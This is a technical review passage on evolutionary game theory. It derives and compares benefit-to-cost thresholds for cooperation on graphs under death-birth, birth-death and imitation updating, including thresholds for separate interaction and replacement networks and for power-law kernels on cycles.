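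This condition depends on the network only through its size. Taylor, Day and Wild obtained the same result in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007) by adding up effects on relatives, and noted that the condition is identical to the one for a randomly mixing population.

The exception is self-interaction. If an individual's kernel gives weight p(1) to its own site, the threshold becomes (Np(1) − 1)/(N − 1), which is close to p(1) in a large population. With N = 100 and p(1) = 0.25, the threshold cost is about 0.24b. But a cooperator gets back 0.25b from its own act, which is more than the cost, so this is hardly altruism. The condition has the same form as Taylor's b/n > c for patches, where 1/n is the share of the benefit that returns to the altruist.

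### The DB threshold

Under DB, the benefit is multiplied by q(1) − q(3), which for 100 sites is 48u on the cycle, 23u with four neighbours and 10.5u with eight. The cost is multiplied by 98u in all three cases. In general, with k equally weighted neighbours, cooperation is favoured if

c/b < (N/k − 2)/(N − 2),

which tends to 1/k as N grows.

| | Threshold, large population | Threshold, 100 sites | Critical b/c, 100 sites |
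|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 1/2 | 0.490 | 2.04 |
| Lattice, four neighbours | 1/4 | 0.235 | 4.26 |
| Lattice, eight neighbours | 1/8 | 0.107 | 9.33 |

The value for the cycle agrees with the one derived from the border between cooperators and defectors. The finite-size correction lowers the threshold by 2% on the cycle but by 14% on the lattice with eight neighbours, because the correction depends on the size of a neighbourhood relative to the population. The threshold is zero when each individual neighbours half the population, and −1/(N − 1), as under BD, when everyone neighbours everyone else.

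The derivation also shows why links between an individual's neighbours do not affect the threshold. Such links form triangles, which change p(3), the chance of returning in three steps, but the DB condition depends only on p(1) and p(2). The 1/k in the threshold is p(2), the chance that a step to a game partner followed by a replacement step leads back to the start.

More frequent mutation breaks up clusters and makes cooperation harder. The DB condition in terms of q(1), q(2) and q(3) still holds, but their values change. On a very long cycle with a mutation rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.41 instead of 0.5. Allen and Nowak report that the critical benefit-to-cost ratio rose with the mutation rate in every family of networks for which it had been calculated.

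Imitation, where an individual may also keep its own type, falls between the two rules. A cooperator's payoff must exceed a weighted average of f(1) and f(2), with weights 2/(k + 2) and k/(k + 2). In a large population, the threshold for c/b is 1/(k + 2), or 1/6 on a lattice with four neighbours. On such a lattice with 100 sites, b/c must exceed 6.56.

### Neighbours with unequal weights

Real neighbours are rarely equally important. The derivation allows for this because p(2) has a simple form for any symmetric kernel: it is the sum of the squared weights, Σ e(i,j)². Allen and Nowak call the inverse of this sum the Simpson degree, κ. It measures the effective number of neighbours, and it equals k when all k weights are the same. Without self-interaction, the DB threshold is

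(N/κ − 2)/(N − 2),

or about 1/κ in a large population.

For a given number of neighbours, unequal weights always raise the threshold. If the links around a cycle alternate between strong and weak, each individual might have one neighbour with weight 2/3 and one with weight 1/3. The squared weights then add up to 5/9, so κ is 1.8 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.56. On a lattice with eight neighbours, giving each of the four nearest a weight of 0.2 and each diagonal one 0.05 reduces κ from 8 to 5.9.

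The effect can be large in a social network. Someone who gives 80% of their time to four close friends and divides the rest equally among 40 acquaintances has 44 neighbours but a Simpson degree of only 6.2. Cooperation then requires b/c to exceed about 6, not 44, provided that everyone divides their time this way, people copy one another in the same proportions as they interact, and the network looks the same from every position. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) ext
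ends the idea to networks that need only have the same total weight at each site, using a related measure called the effective degree.

### How the rule was found and proved

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues had already found the rule b/c > k in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), using pair approximation. This method tracks the share of cooperators and how often neighbours have the same type, and estimates all larger patterns from these frequencies. It treats the network as an endless tree without loops and assumes the population is much larger than k.

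When selection is weak, neighbourhoods settle into a typical composition long before the overall share of cooperators changes much. In that composition, if one neighbour is left out of the count, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site, that site is the neighbour left out. The cooperator's total payoff is higher by b because of its additional cooperating neighbour, and lower by kc because it helps all k of its neighbours. It therefore has the advantage if b exceeds kc, which gives the rule.

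Under BD, the cooperator also helps the defector it competes with, so the two receive equal help and differ only in the cost the cooperator bears, as on the cycle.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule b/c > k on cycles, lattices and several kinds of random network, with 100 or 500 individuals and a million runs per setting. They found that the rule seemed necessary but not sufficient, and that it fit better in the larger populations. The exact threshold explains this on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. With ten neighbours, b/c must exceed 12.25 in a population of 100 and 10.4 in a population of 500.

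Pair approximation is not a proof, and it ignores loops, which are common in lattices, so it is somewhat surprising that it gave the right answer for them. A year later, Taylor and colleagues supplied an exact argument for networks in which any two sites can be exchanged without altering the structure. In their examples, the critical ratio varies considerably with population size. It is 3.4 for two connected rings of 18 individuals, each with three neighbours, and 6 for two rings of five. They also simulated networks of 6 to 20 individuals with three neighbours each, with 10,000 runs for each combination of size and benefit. The formula predicted when cooperation would spread, even though the cost was 10% of baseline fitness, which is not especially weak selection.

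Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, removed the symmetry requirement. The proof covers every finite connected network in which all individuals have k neighbours. It treats DB as a small change to the voter model, in which individuals copy random neighbours regardless of payoff. Tracing ancestry backwards in the voter model produces random walks that merge when they meet, and the average meeting times determine the effect of weak selection. If n cooperators start at random sites, payoffs are summed over neighbours and fitness is 1 − ω + ωΠ, their chance of taking over is

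n/N + ω·[kn(N − n)/(2N(N − 1))]·[b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)],

plus terms of order ω². The last bracket is the DB condition from the identity-by-descent argument, and its sign does not depend on n.

For example, when c = 1 and ω = 0.001, a lone cooperator among 100 individuals with four neighbours each has a 1.03% chance of taking over if b is 5, compared with the neutral 1%. If b is 4.1, its chance is slightly below 1%, even though b/c exceeds k.

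Chen's result averages over random starting positions. In *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) derived the condition for each arrangement of cooperators and defectors by comparing the cooperators' chance of taking over with its value without selection. Under BD, selection does not favour cooperation for any arrangement. Under DB, the critical ratio depends on the arrangement but approaches k for all of them as the population grows.

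On a 10-by-10 lattice with four neighbours and edges that wrap around, the formula gives a b/c threshold of 4.26 for a lone cooperator and 4.23 for two side by side. In very small networks, the arrangement of cooperators can determine whether any ratio favours them. In one example, no benefit is large enough to favour a lone cooperator, but a certain group of cooperators is favoured if b/c exceeds 42. In another, a lone cooperator is favoured only if b/c exceeds 28, and if more cooperators are added in the wrong places, no ratio favours their success.

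These proofs for finite networks fix the population size and then let selection become weak. How weak it must be may depend on the network. Cox, Durrett and Perkins (2011), in *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations*, worked directly with infinite lattices. They needed a different criterion because an infinite lattice has no neutral fixation probability of 1/N to compare with. By their criterion, cooperators take over if, whenever infinitely many are present at the start, every finite region eventually contains only cooperators and stays that way. In three or more dimensions, if selection is weak enough, cooperators take over when b/c > k and defectors take over when b/c < k. On a cubic lattice with six neighbours, the threshold is therefore c/b = 1/6.

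Three dimensions matter because random walks can then miss each other forever, which allows both types to persist in the voter model at any density. Viewed on a large enough scale, the local density x of cooperators spreads like heat while also changing at a rate proportional to

(b/k − c)·x(1 − x).

In a well-mixed population, the replicator equation gave −c·x(1 − x) as the rate of change of x, the fraction of cooperators. The lattice changes −c to b/k − c, so cooperators take over if c < b/k and defectors take over if c > b/k.

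### What is proved without weak selection

Stronger selection makes the mathematics much harder, because payoffs then alter the clusters themselves. On a long cycle, however, the DB threshold does not change at all. When payoffs serve directly as fitness, Allen and Nowak give the condition as

R(R + S) > P(P + T),

where R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, S is a cooperator's payoff against a defector, and T is a defector's against a cooperator. Fitness cannot be negative, so a constant h of at least c has to be added to each payoff in the donation game. The condition then simplifies to (b − 2c)(b − c + 2h) > 0, or b > 2c, whatever the value of h.

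That result concerns a single cooperator or defector in a uniform population. Evilsizor and Lanchier studied an infinite line on which both types are scattered at random, again using payoffs directly as fitness. They say cooperators win if the probability of finding one at any given site tends to 1. Short stretches of defectors make this harder. When only two defectors separate two groups of cooperators, each defector has a cooperator to exploit, and the cooperators lose sites on average.

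With b = 3, c = 1 and h = 1.5, a border with at least three defectors beyond it advances at rate 0.57 and retreats at rate 0.46. With only two defectors beyond it, the border advances at rate 0.40 and still retreats at 0.46. The theorem guarantees that cooperators win if the two net rates sum to more than zero, as they do here. For this value of h, that condition requires b to exceed about 2.7c. Cooperators may well also win for some values of b between 2c and 2.7c, but the theorem does not show whether they do.

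Much less is known about the square lattice. Tracing ancestry through random walks no longer works, so Evilsizor and Lanchier compared the process with simpler ones whose outcome is known, which gives cruder bounds. For the donation game with eight neighbours, they proved that defectors win if b is below about 1.04c. This is far below the weak-selection threshold of 8c, and they relied on simulations for values of b above 1.04c.

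## The cost threshold when the two neighbourhoods differ

*Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) points out that we seldom interact regularly with our role models, and that close friends and professional contacts often form separate networks. When the neighbours people interact with differ from those they copy, the rule b/c > k no longer applies, because each individual has one number of neighbours for interaction and another for copying. The threshold depends instead on how much the two neighbourhoods overlap.

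### Shared links and the hg/l rule

Their model places the same individuals on two networks. Each individual has h partners on the interaction network and g neighbours on the replacement network, and l individuals belong to both groups. Under death-birth (DB) updating, weak selection favours cooperation in a large population if

b/c > hg/l.

Suppose everyone plays with eight colleagues and copies six people, four of whom are among those eight. For selection to favour cooperation, b/c must then exceed 8 × 6/4 = 12. If the two networks are the same, h, g and l all equal k and the rule reduces to b/c > k. If they share no links, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

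The overlap matters because only replacement copies strategies between neighbours and so makes them alike. In the large random networks that Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed, the 1/(g − 1) chance of a shared ancestor therefore applies to every pair of replacement neighbours, whether or not they also play each other. A game partner who is not a replacement neighbour is in effect a random member of the population.

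The rule follows from counting the help that a cooperator and a defector receive when they compete for an empty site. Each has l shared links, and the link to the empty site is one of them with probability l/g. That leaves an average of l(g − 1)/g shared links to other individuals. The probability that the individual at the end of such a link is a cooperator is higher by 1/(g − 1) for the cooperator than for the defector. The cooperator therefore has l/g more cooperating partners on average. These are worth bl/g, and its own games have a total cost of hc, so it has the advantage if bl/g exceeds hc. In the example with colleagues, it has two-thirds of an additional cooperating partner and bears the cost of eight games, so b must exceed 12c.

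The same calculation gives a replicator equation for an infinite population. The fraction x of cooperators changes at a rate proportional to

(lb/(hg) − c)·x(1 − x).

As l becomes small relative to h or g, the first term disappears and the well-mixed result returns.

Selection favours cooperation only if the two networks share links in the donation game, but this requirement does not hold in the snowdrift game, where two cooperators split the cost. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that in the snowdrift game, DB favours cooperation over defection without any overlap if b/c exceeds 1.5. This threshold falls to 1.1 when the two networks are identical and each individual has four neighbours.

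Under DB, h and g are interchangeable. Having many partners and few role models is exactly as bad as the reverse, for a given number of shared links. Imitation, in which an individual may also keep its own type, breaks this symmetry. The condition becomes

b/c > h(g + 2)/l.

Ohtsuki and colleagues interpret the added 2 as a loop on the replacement network. An individual competes for its own site but does not play with itself, so the loop adds to the competition but not to the overlap. With four shared links, b/c must exceed 10 when each individual has four partners and eight replacement neighbours, and 12 when it has eight partners and four replacement neighbours.

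### Simulations on pairs of random networks

The rule comes from pair approximation, so Ohtsuki and colleagues tested it with simulations. They built a random replacement network, used l of each individual's links for games as well, and added h − l links for games only. For each setting, they generated 3,000 pairs of networks and ran the process 5,000 times on each pair. Each run started with one cooperator at a random site and ended when one type had taken over. The populations had 100 or 500 individuals, and the selection strength ω was 0.1.

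They then looked for the c/b at which a lone cooperator's chance of taking over crossed the neutral value of 1/N. Exchanging h and g made no difference under DB, as the rule predicts. But the simulated thresholds were consistently lower than the predicted c/b, by about 0.018 in populations of 100 and 0.0035 in populations of 500, with little variation between networks. Ohtsuki and colleagues attributed this shortfall to population size, since it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, and concluded that b/c has to be slightly larger than the rule suggests.

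For the donation game, the threshold requires the selection strength ω to be small, but not Nω. A value of ω = 0.1 can therefore still count as weak selection in a population of N = 500, even though Nω is 50.

### Kernel overlap and the exact threshold

An exact result explains the shift. It uses the kernel overlap,

S = Σ w(i,j)·e(j,i),

where the sum runs over all other individuals j. This is the chance that one game step followed by one replacement step leads back to the start. On the two networks above, each of the l shared neighbours contributes 1/h × 1/g, so S is l/(hg) and the rule for large populations is simply c/b < S.

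Allen and Nowak proved that, without self-links, DB favours cooperation under weak selection if

c/b < (NS − 2)/(N − 2).

Both kernels must be symmetric, and the two networks together must look the same from every site. The kernels must also commute, meaning that a game step followed by a replacement step is as likely to reach any given site as the same two steps in reverse order. Cycles and wrapped lattices meet these conditions if the weights depend only on the distance and direction between sites.

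The proof extends the argument from identity by descent to walks with two kinds of step. Let q(n,m) be the chance that the individuals at the two ends of a walk with n replacement steps and m game steps are identical by descent, and let p(n,m) be the chance that the walk ends where it began. Going back one birth leads from an offspring to its parent, which adds a replacement step and never a game step. When the mutation rate u is small,

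q(n,m) − q(n + 1,m) = u(Np(n,m) − 1).

DB compares a cooperator with individuals two replacement steps away, and each of them receives help from partners one game step further on. The condition is therefore

b[q(0,1) − q(2,1)] > c[q(0,0) − q(2,0)].

The first bracket is the sum of two differences. The first difference is −u, because one game step never returns to its start, and the second is u(NS − 1), so the bracket equals u(NS − 2). The bracket on the right is u(N − 2), as it was with one neighbourhood.

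Birth-death (BD) updating compares a cooperator with individuals only one replacement step away, so the benefit is multiplied by q(0,1) − q(1,1). This factor equals −u for every interaction kernel without self-links. The condition is again −b > (N − 1)c, which does not depend on S.

The exact DB threshold is below S by

2(1 − S)/(N − 2).

S ranges from 1/18 to 2/15 across the combinations of h, g and l that Ohtsuki and colleagues list for their DB simulations. This gives a gap of 0.0177 to 0.0193 for 100 individuals and 0.0035 to 0.0038 for 500, compared with simulated shifts of 0.018 and 0.0035. In the formula, 1 − S is close to 1 for all the networks, which explains why the shift hardly varied between them.

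In small populations, the b/c threshold can be well above the value given by the rule for large populations. With h = g = 6 and l = 2, that rule requires b/c to exceed 18, while the exact formula gives thresholds of 27.6 for 100 individuals and 19.3 for 500. For 100 individuals, the equivalent threshold for c/b is about a third lower, at 0.036 instead of 0.056.

The fit was worse for imitation, and Ohtsuki and colleagues suspected that imitation needs a different correction for population size. Allen and Nowak's exact formula for imitation supports this. With the same h, g and l and a population of 100, the gap is 0.017 under imitation and 0.019 under DB.

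The random networks in the simulations lack the symmetry that the theorem requires, so the theorem does not guarantee the close agreement. Chen's proof does not need that symmetry, but it assumes one shared network. According to Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, exact methods based on how long ago lines of descent met now cover any population structure under weak selection. A separate interaction network is one of the easier extensions, because it changes the payoffs but not the ancestry. The drawback is that the computation involves an N² × N² matrix. The largest population that Wang, Li and Szolnoki found in the literature had about 5,000 individuals.

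Taylor and colleagues had already reached the same DB condition. In their version, S is the average replacement weight between an individual and a random partner, which is the chance that the individual's next offspring displaces that partner. Cooperation depends on being likely to displace the individuals one helps because the individuals whose sites one's offspring can take are also the ones most likely to be one's offspring.

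Some overlap would arise by chance, but too little to support cooperation. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, note that selection cannot favour cooperation if S is below 2/N. If everyone plays equally with everyone else, wherever their offspring settle, S is 1/(N − 1), about half that minimum. The DB threshold is then −1/(N − 1), the same as under BD.

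### Four or eight neighbours on a square lattice

The square lattice shows how the overlap behaves when one neighbourhood grows. The table uses equal weights within each neighbourhood. Its last column is for a wrapped lattice of 11 by 11 sites. (The side needs to be odd, because on an even-sided lattice diagonal steps reach only half the sites, and neither type could take over the whole population from a single individual.)

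| Game partners | Replacement neighbours | S | Critical b/c, large population | Critical b/c, 121 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nearest | Four nearest | 1/4 | 4 | 4.21 |
| All eight | Four nearest | 1/8 | 8 | 9.07 |
| Four nearest | All eight | 1/8 | 8 | 9.07 |
| All eight | All eight | 1/8 | 8 | 9.07 |
| Four nearest | Four diagonal | 0 | None | None |

Widening either neighbourhood from four to eight neighbours doubles the critical ratio. Widening the other as well has no further effect, because it doubles the number of shared neighbours but halves the weight of each in the second kernel. In the last row the neighbourhoods are equally small and close together, yet DB never favours cooperation, at least when selection is weak.

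The table shows that the two networks can differ without making it harder for cooperation to evolve, so Ohtsuki and colleagues' claim that any deviation from identical networks makes it harder is slightly too strong. If both neighbourhoods have eight members, restricting replacement to the nearest four leaves the critical ratio at 8. Their own rule gives the same answer, because removing a replacement link lowers g and l together. Adding a replacement link to a non-partner raises the ratio from 8 to 9, and moving an existing link to a non-partner raises it to 9.1.

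When the game weights are unequal, identical kernels can be worse for cooperation than different ones. S is an average of the game weights in which each individual counts in proportion to its replacement weight, so for a fixed interaction kernel, S rises as replacement concentrates on the most frequent partners.

Suppose each individual on the lattice plays with its four nearest neighbours with weight 0.2 each and with its four diagonal neighbours with weight 0.05 each. If the replacement kernel is the same, S is 0.17 and b/c must exceed 5.9 in a large population. If offspring settle only on the four nearest sites, S is 0.2 and b/c need only exceed 5. No other replacement kernel gives a lower threshold, because S is an average of the interaction weights and cannot exceed the largest of them, 0.2.

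The formula for S treats the two kernels alike, so the same reasoning applies if dispersal is fixed and individuals can choose their partners. Taylor and colleagues conclude that cooperation can invade if individuals choose partners to whom they have relatively strong replacement links. The overlap between the two kernels thus sets the threshold, and matching the kernels is a good way to obtain a high overlap when all neighbours count equally.

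### Reconciling the two claims about range

Bahk and colleagues argue that interaction and competition need different length scales, while Ohtsuki and colleagues argue that cooperation does best when the interaction and replacement networks are the same. A cycle of 100 sites shows how both claims can be true.

Suppose offspring settle on either of the two sites next to their parent, and a cooperator helps a partner one, two or three sites away. According to Grafen and Archetti's circles of compensation, selection can favour this help only if the cooperator is more closely related to the partner than to the individuals who lose out as a result. Those individuals are one replacement step from the partner under BD and two under DB.

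The table shows the chance that each party is *not* identical by descent with the cooperator, as a multiple of the mutation rate. Smaller numbers mean closer relatives.

| Distance to partner | Partner | Average loser, BD | Average loser, DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 98 | 147 |
| 2 | 196 | 195 | 194 |
| 3 | 291 | 290 | 289 |

Helping is favoured in only one entry, where the rule is DB and the partner is on an adjacent site, where offspring settle. The first claim is correct that the losers should be further away, and the second is correct that games should take place where offspring settle. Identical kernels under DB meet both conditions, because the game and replacement each cover one step while effective competition covers two.

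The middle row also shows that, on this cycle, a partner two sites away is a close relative, with a value of 196 compared with about 1,667 for two individuals picked at random. In large random networks, partners outside the replacement neighbourhood are unrelated. Helping the partner on the cycle still fails under DB because the partner and the cooperator compete for the site between them, so a quarter of the loss falls on the cooperator itself.

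Wang and Szolnoki's generalised DB process makes it possible to change the range of competition gradually. The individual chosen for replacement may keep its site, and its fitness counts with weight v, while its neighbours' fitness counts with weight 1 − v. At v = 0 this is ordinary DB. As v increases, a larger part of the competition is between individuals one replacement step apart, and the threshold for a large population falls to

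c/b < S(1 − v)/(1 + v).

Setting v to 1/(g + 1) gives each individual the same weight as each of its neighbours. This is imitation, and the formula then gives the h(g + 2)/l rule.

They tested the process on a 20-by-20 lattice with the same four neighbours for games and replacement, starting from equal numbers of both types. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the final share of cooperators passed one half near the predicted values of b/c, 4.06 for v = 0 and 9.62 for v = 0.4. Shortening the range of competition without changing either kernel more than doubled the b/c that cooperation needed. They also derived the formula for differing neighbourhoods but simulated only identical ones.

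### Is the explanation by scales complete?

Allen and Nowak object to the usual explanation of why cooperation fails under BD, which is that individuals compete at the same distance at which they play. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing where the games are played doesn't help. The BD condition is the same for every interaction kernel without self-links. In the table for the cycle, partners two or three sites away are beyond the range of BD competition, yet selection still doesn't favour helping them.

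The objection also applies to Allen and colleagues' 2019 explanation for networks with a single neighbourhood. They argued that helping a neighbour under BD raises the chance that this neighbour's offspring will replace the helper. That is true when partners are replacement neighbours. If the two networks share no links, a partner's offspring cannot take the helper's site directly, yet BD still does not favour cooperation.

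Allen and Nowak propose comparing how much help different individuals receive. Under BD, individuals one replacement step from a cooperator receive slightly more help on average than the cooperator does, because q(1,1) is greater than q(0,1). Under DB, the cooperator receives more help than individuals two steps away, provided S exceeds 2/N. This comparison is exact and covers every interaction kernel, but it is less satisfying as an explanation because it doesn't show why a cooperator's neighbours do so well under BD even when the cooperator never plays with them.

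Débarre and colleagues offer an explanation that still relies on spatial scales. Under BD, an individual's offspring and its competitors are both one replacement step away. Individuals therefore compete directly with their own offspring, whoever they play with, and this competition cancels the advantage of living among relatives. On this account, BD fails to favour cooperation because competition has the same range as *dispersal*, regardless of the range of the games. This seems to answer most of Allen and Nowak's objection, although it means giving up the usual wording.

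The share of a cooperator's effective competition that is with its own game partners is also a poor predictor of the threshold under DB. On the square lattice, this share is half with eight partners and four replacement neighbours, a quarter with four partners and eight replacement neighbours, and three-eighths with eight of each, yet the critical ratio is 8 in all three cases. With nearest neighbours for games and diagonal ones for replacement, the share is zero, but no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

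## Games and competition that decay with distance on a cycle

Individuals with a neighbourhood of four or eight sites play with everyone inside it and nobody outside, but many real interactions weaken gradually with distance. Bahk and colleagues model both the game and replacement as decaying with distance on a cycle. The exponent α sets how quickly the game decays, and the exponent β sets how quickly replacement does.

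Physicists use the same method to model magnets. Lengthening the range of the forces along a line of atoms makes the line behave more like a well-mixed system, so one exponent can describe anything from strictly local to fully mixed interaction. Using separate exponents for the game and for competition allows either one to be local while the other is global.

### The model

On a cycle of N = 2n + 1 sites, the interaction and replacement weights between two individuals at distance r are

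w(r) = r^(−α)/(2ζ_n(α)) and e(r) = r^(−β)/(2ζ_n(β)),

where ζ_n(α) = 1 + 2^(−α) + … + n^(−α). Dividing by twice this sum makes the weights on the two sides add up to 1. If the exponent is above 1, ζ_n(α) approaches a finite limit as the cycle grows. The limit is the Riemann zeta function ζ(α), and ζ(2), for example, is π²/6, or about 1.64.

The table shows how an individual on a very long cycle divides its games or its offspring among the sites.

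| Exponent | Each adjacent site | Each site two away | Each site three away | All sites more than ten away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19.1% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 7.6% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 46.2% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Infinite | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bahk and colleagues illustrate the payoffs with seven individuals and α = 2. The weights at distances 1, 2 and 3 are 36/98, 9/98 and 4/98. A cooperator's payoff is (17/98)b − c if the only other cooperators are one of the individuals two sites away and both individuals three sites away.

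Reproduction follows the death-birth (DB) rule with fitness exp(ωΠ), except that everyone in the population competes for each empty site, with replacement weights e(r). The offspring occasionally mutates to the other type.

### When only adjacent individuals compete for a site

When β is infinite, only the two individuals beside the empty site compete for it. If mutation is negligible, the population then changes only at the borders between blocks of cooperators and defectors, as in the nearest-neighbour game.

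Suppose half of a long cycle cooperates, in one block, and the first defector beyond the border dies. The last cooperator competes for the site with the second defector. The last cooperator plays half its games with cooperators, so it earns b/2 − c. The second defector is one site too far from the block to have a cooperator beside it, so it misses the share w(1) of its games and earns b/2 − b·w(1). The cooperator's lead is therefore b·w(1) − c. If the last cooperator dies instead, the second-last cooperator has the same lead over the first defector. The border tends to move in the cooperators' favour if

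c/b < w(1) = 1/(2ζ(α)).

For α = 2 this is 3/π², or about 0.30, compared with 1/2 when the game is also limited to adjacent individuals.

Selection strength ω does not affect the direction in which the border tends to move, because a contestant with lead X wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ωX)), which exceeds one half whenever X and ω are positive. A larger ω only makes the movement more predictable. Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017) also observe, in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, that only payoff differences enter the DB probabilities in the nearest-neighbour game with exponential fitness.

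The half-and-half arrangement leaves out small blocks, which do worse. When a block of m cooperators could grow by one, the cooperators' lead is

X(m) = b[w(1) − w(m) − w(m + 1)] − c.

The two subtracted terms arise because the block of cooperators ends a short distance away. With α = 2 and c = 0.25b, the lead is negative for one or two cooperators and barely positive for three.

These leads are enough to compare the two fixation probabilities exactly. When a block of m + 1 could shrink by one, the contestants' payoffs again differ by X(m), so the chance of growing from m to m + 1, divided by the chance of shrinking back, is exp(ωX(m)). The last individual of either type dies with probability 1/N regardless of payoff. Multiplying the ratios for every m from 1 to N − 2 gives a lone cooperator's chance of taking over divided by a lone defector's:

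exp(ω[b(N·w(1) − 2) − c(N − 2)]).

At any selection strength ω, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector when c/b is below (N·w(1) − 2)/(N − 2). For 128 individuals with α = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.25, the cooperator is 1.12 times as likely to take over as the defector if ω is 0.02, and more than 300 times as likely if ω is 1.

This agrees with the results of Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014) in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* for the case where individuals play and compete only with their adjacent neighbors. They derived the fixation probabilities in closed form for any selection strength. In a very large population, a lone cooperator has a non-negligible chance of taking over only if c is below b/2.

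The argument fails for finite β because an offspring can then settle far from its parent and start a new block, and strong selection affects which blocks survive.

### Equal exponents and the conjecture

If α = β, a single kernel describes both processes, and the weak-selection threshold in a large population is the inverse of the Simpson degree κ:

1/κ = ζ(2α)/(2ζ(α)²).

At α = 2, κ is exactly 5. Each individual plays with the whole population, but the benefit required for cooperation is the same as if each had five equally important neighbours.

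Bahk and colleagues looked for a formula that would include both this result and the one for infinite β. They proposed

c/b < ζ_n(α + β)/(2ζ_n(α)ζ_n(β)).

Setting β = α recovers the weak-selection result. If β is infinite, ζ_n(β) and the ratio ζ_n(α + β)/ζ_n(β) both equal 1, which leaves 1/(2ζ_n(α)). However, other formulas would also fit these two special cases. Bahk and colleagues could not prove theirs, so they presented it as a conjecture and supported it with simulations.

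### The conjecture is the kernel overlap

For weak selection and a large population, the conjecture follows from the theorem for two different kernels, under which the DB threshold approaches the kernel overlap S. On the cycle, S is a sum over both sides and all distances:

S = 2·Σ w(r)e(r) = 2·Σ r^(−α)r^(−β)/(4ζ_n(α)ζ_n(β)) = ζ_n(α + β)/(2ζ_n(α)ζ_n(β)).

This is the conjectured formula. The theorem's conditions hold because both weights depend only on distance.

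The theorem, which Allen and Nowak published in 2014, also includes a correction for population size that the conjecture lacks. For weak selection in a population of any size N, the threshold is (NS − 2)/(N − 2). For infinite β, where S = w(1), the border calculation gives the same threshold at every selection strength.

No one appears to have noticed the connection. Bahk and colleagues cite neither Allen and Nowak's survey nor the earlier papers on separate interaction and replacement networks, and Wang and colleagues do not cite the conjecture in their 2026 review. The substitution is simple enough to check by hand, so the weak-selection part of the conjecture can be treated as settled.

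In a large population, the threshold equals the overlap between the game and replacement kernels whenever both are symmetric and depend only on distance. They need not be power laws; the game could decay exponentially, for example, while replacement has a sharp cutoff. *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions (2021)* gives a more general weak-selection condition for any pair of directed networks, which would cover a current that carries offspring mostly one way around the cycle.

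### Thresholds on an infinite cycle

The formula simplifies for even exponents because the powers of π cancel or combine.

| Exponents (one for games, one for replacement, in either order) | Threshold c/b | Decimal | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1/5 | 0.200 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 2/7 | 0.286 | 3.5 |
| 2 and infinite | 3/π² | 0.304 | 3.29 |
| 4 and 4 | 3/7 | 0.429 | 2.33 |
| 4 and infinite | 45/π⁴ | 0.462 | 2.16 |
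| Infinite and infinite | 1/2 | 0.500 | 2 |

Shortening the range of either process always helps cooperation here, because it concentrates the weights on adjacent sites and so raises S.

When one range is fixed, matching the other to it is therefore not the best choice. If the game has an exponent of 2, the threshold is 0.20 when replacement has the same exponent and 0.30 when replacement is restricted to adjacent sites.

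### Exponents of 1 or less

The threshold is zero on an infinite cycle if either exponent is 1 or less. The sum ζ_n then grows without limit as sites are added, so the share of an individual's games or offspring at any given distance approaches zero. If its games are spread over the whole cycle, hardly any of the help it gives reaches its offspring, even if they land nearby. If its offspring are spread out instead, its neighbours are no more likely than anyone else to be its relatives.

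When the exponent is exactly 1, the decline is very slow because ζ_n(1) grows only logarithmically with n. The table gives S when one exponent is 1 or 1/2 and the other process involves only adjacent individuals, and when both exponents are 1.

| Exponents | N = 128 | N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.036 | 0.0044 |
| 1/2 and infinite | 0.034 | 0.00035 |

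With exponents of 1 and infinity, a population of a billion would still have a threshold of about 0.024. An exponent of 1 therefore hinders cooperation in any real population but does not rule it out, even though the threshold is zero on an infinite cycle.

When thresholds are this low, the correction for population size is no longer small. At α = 0, when everyone plays equally with everyone else, the conjectured formula gives 1/(N − 1), but the exact threshold is −1/(N − 1). The same happens at β = 0.

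The formula can also have the wrong sign for a kernel that does fall with distance. With both exponents at 1/2 and 128 individuals, S is 0.011, but cooperation requires at least 2/N, or 0.016. The exact threshold is about −0.004.

### Reading thresholds off simulations

Bahk and colleagues simulated cycles of 128 individuals with b = 1 and a mutation rate of 0.001. Each run began with a random half-and-half mixture of cooperators and defectors and lasted 6,000 rounds of 128 updates. They averaged the share of cooperators over the last 100 rounds of each run and carried out 4,000 runs.

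They estimated each threshold by comparing cooperators' share of the population with a reference share. They measured the reference at c = 1/2 with both processes limited to adjacent individuals, the one case whose large-population threshold was already known, and used it for all other exponents. For each pair of exponents, the estimated threshold was the range of costs over which the share could not be distinguished from the reference. They did not use one half, the natural reference, because the population was finite and mutation was not negligible.

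The reference share falls steeply as selection becomes stronger. Without mutation, the border calculation predicts it exactly. At c = b/2 = 1/2, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is exp(−ω) for any population size, so the share is 1/(1 + exp(ω)).

| Selection strength ω | Simulated share at c = 1/2 | Predicted share without mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.269 |
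| 5 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

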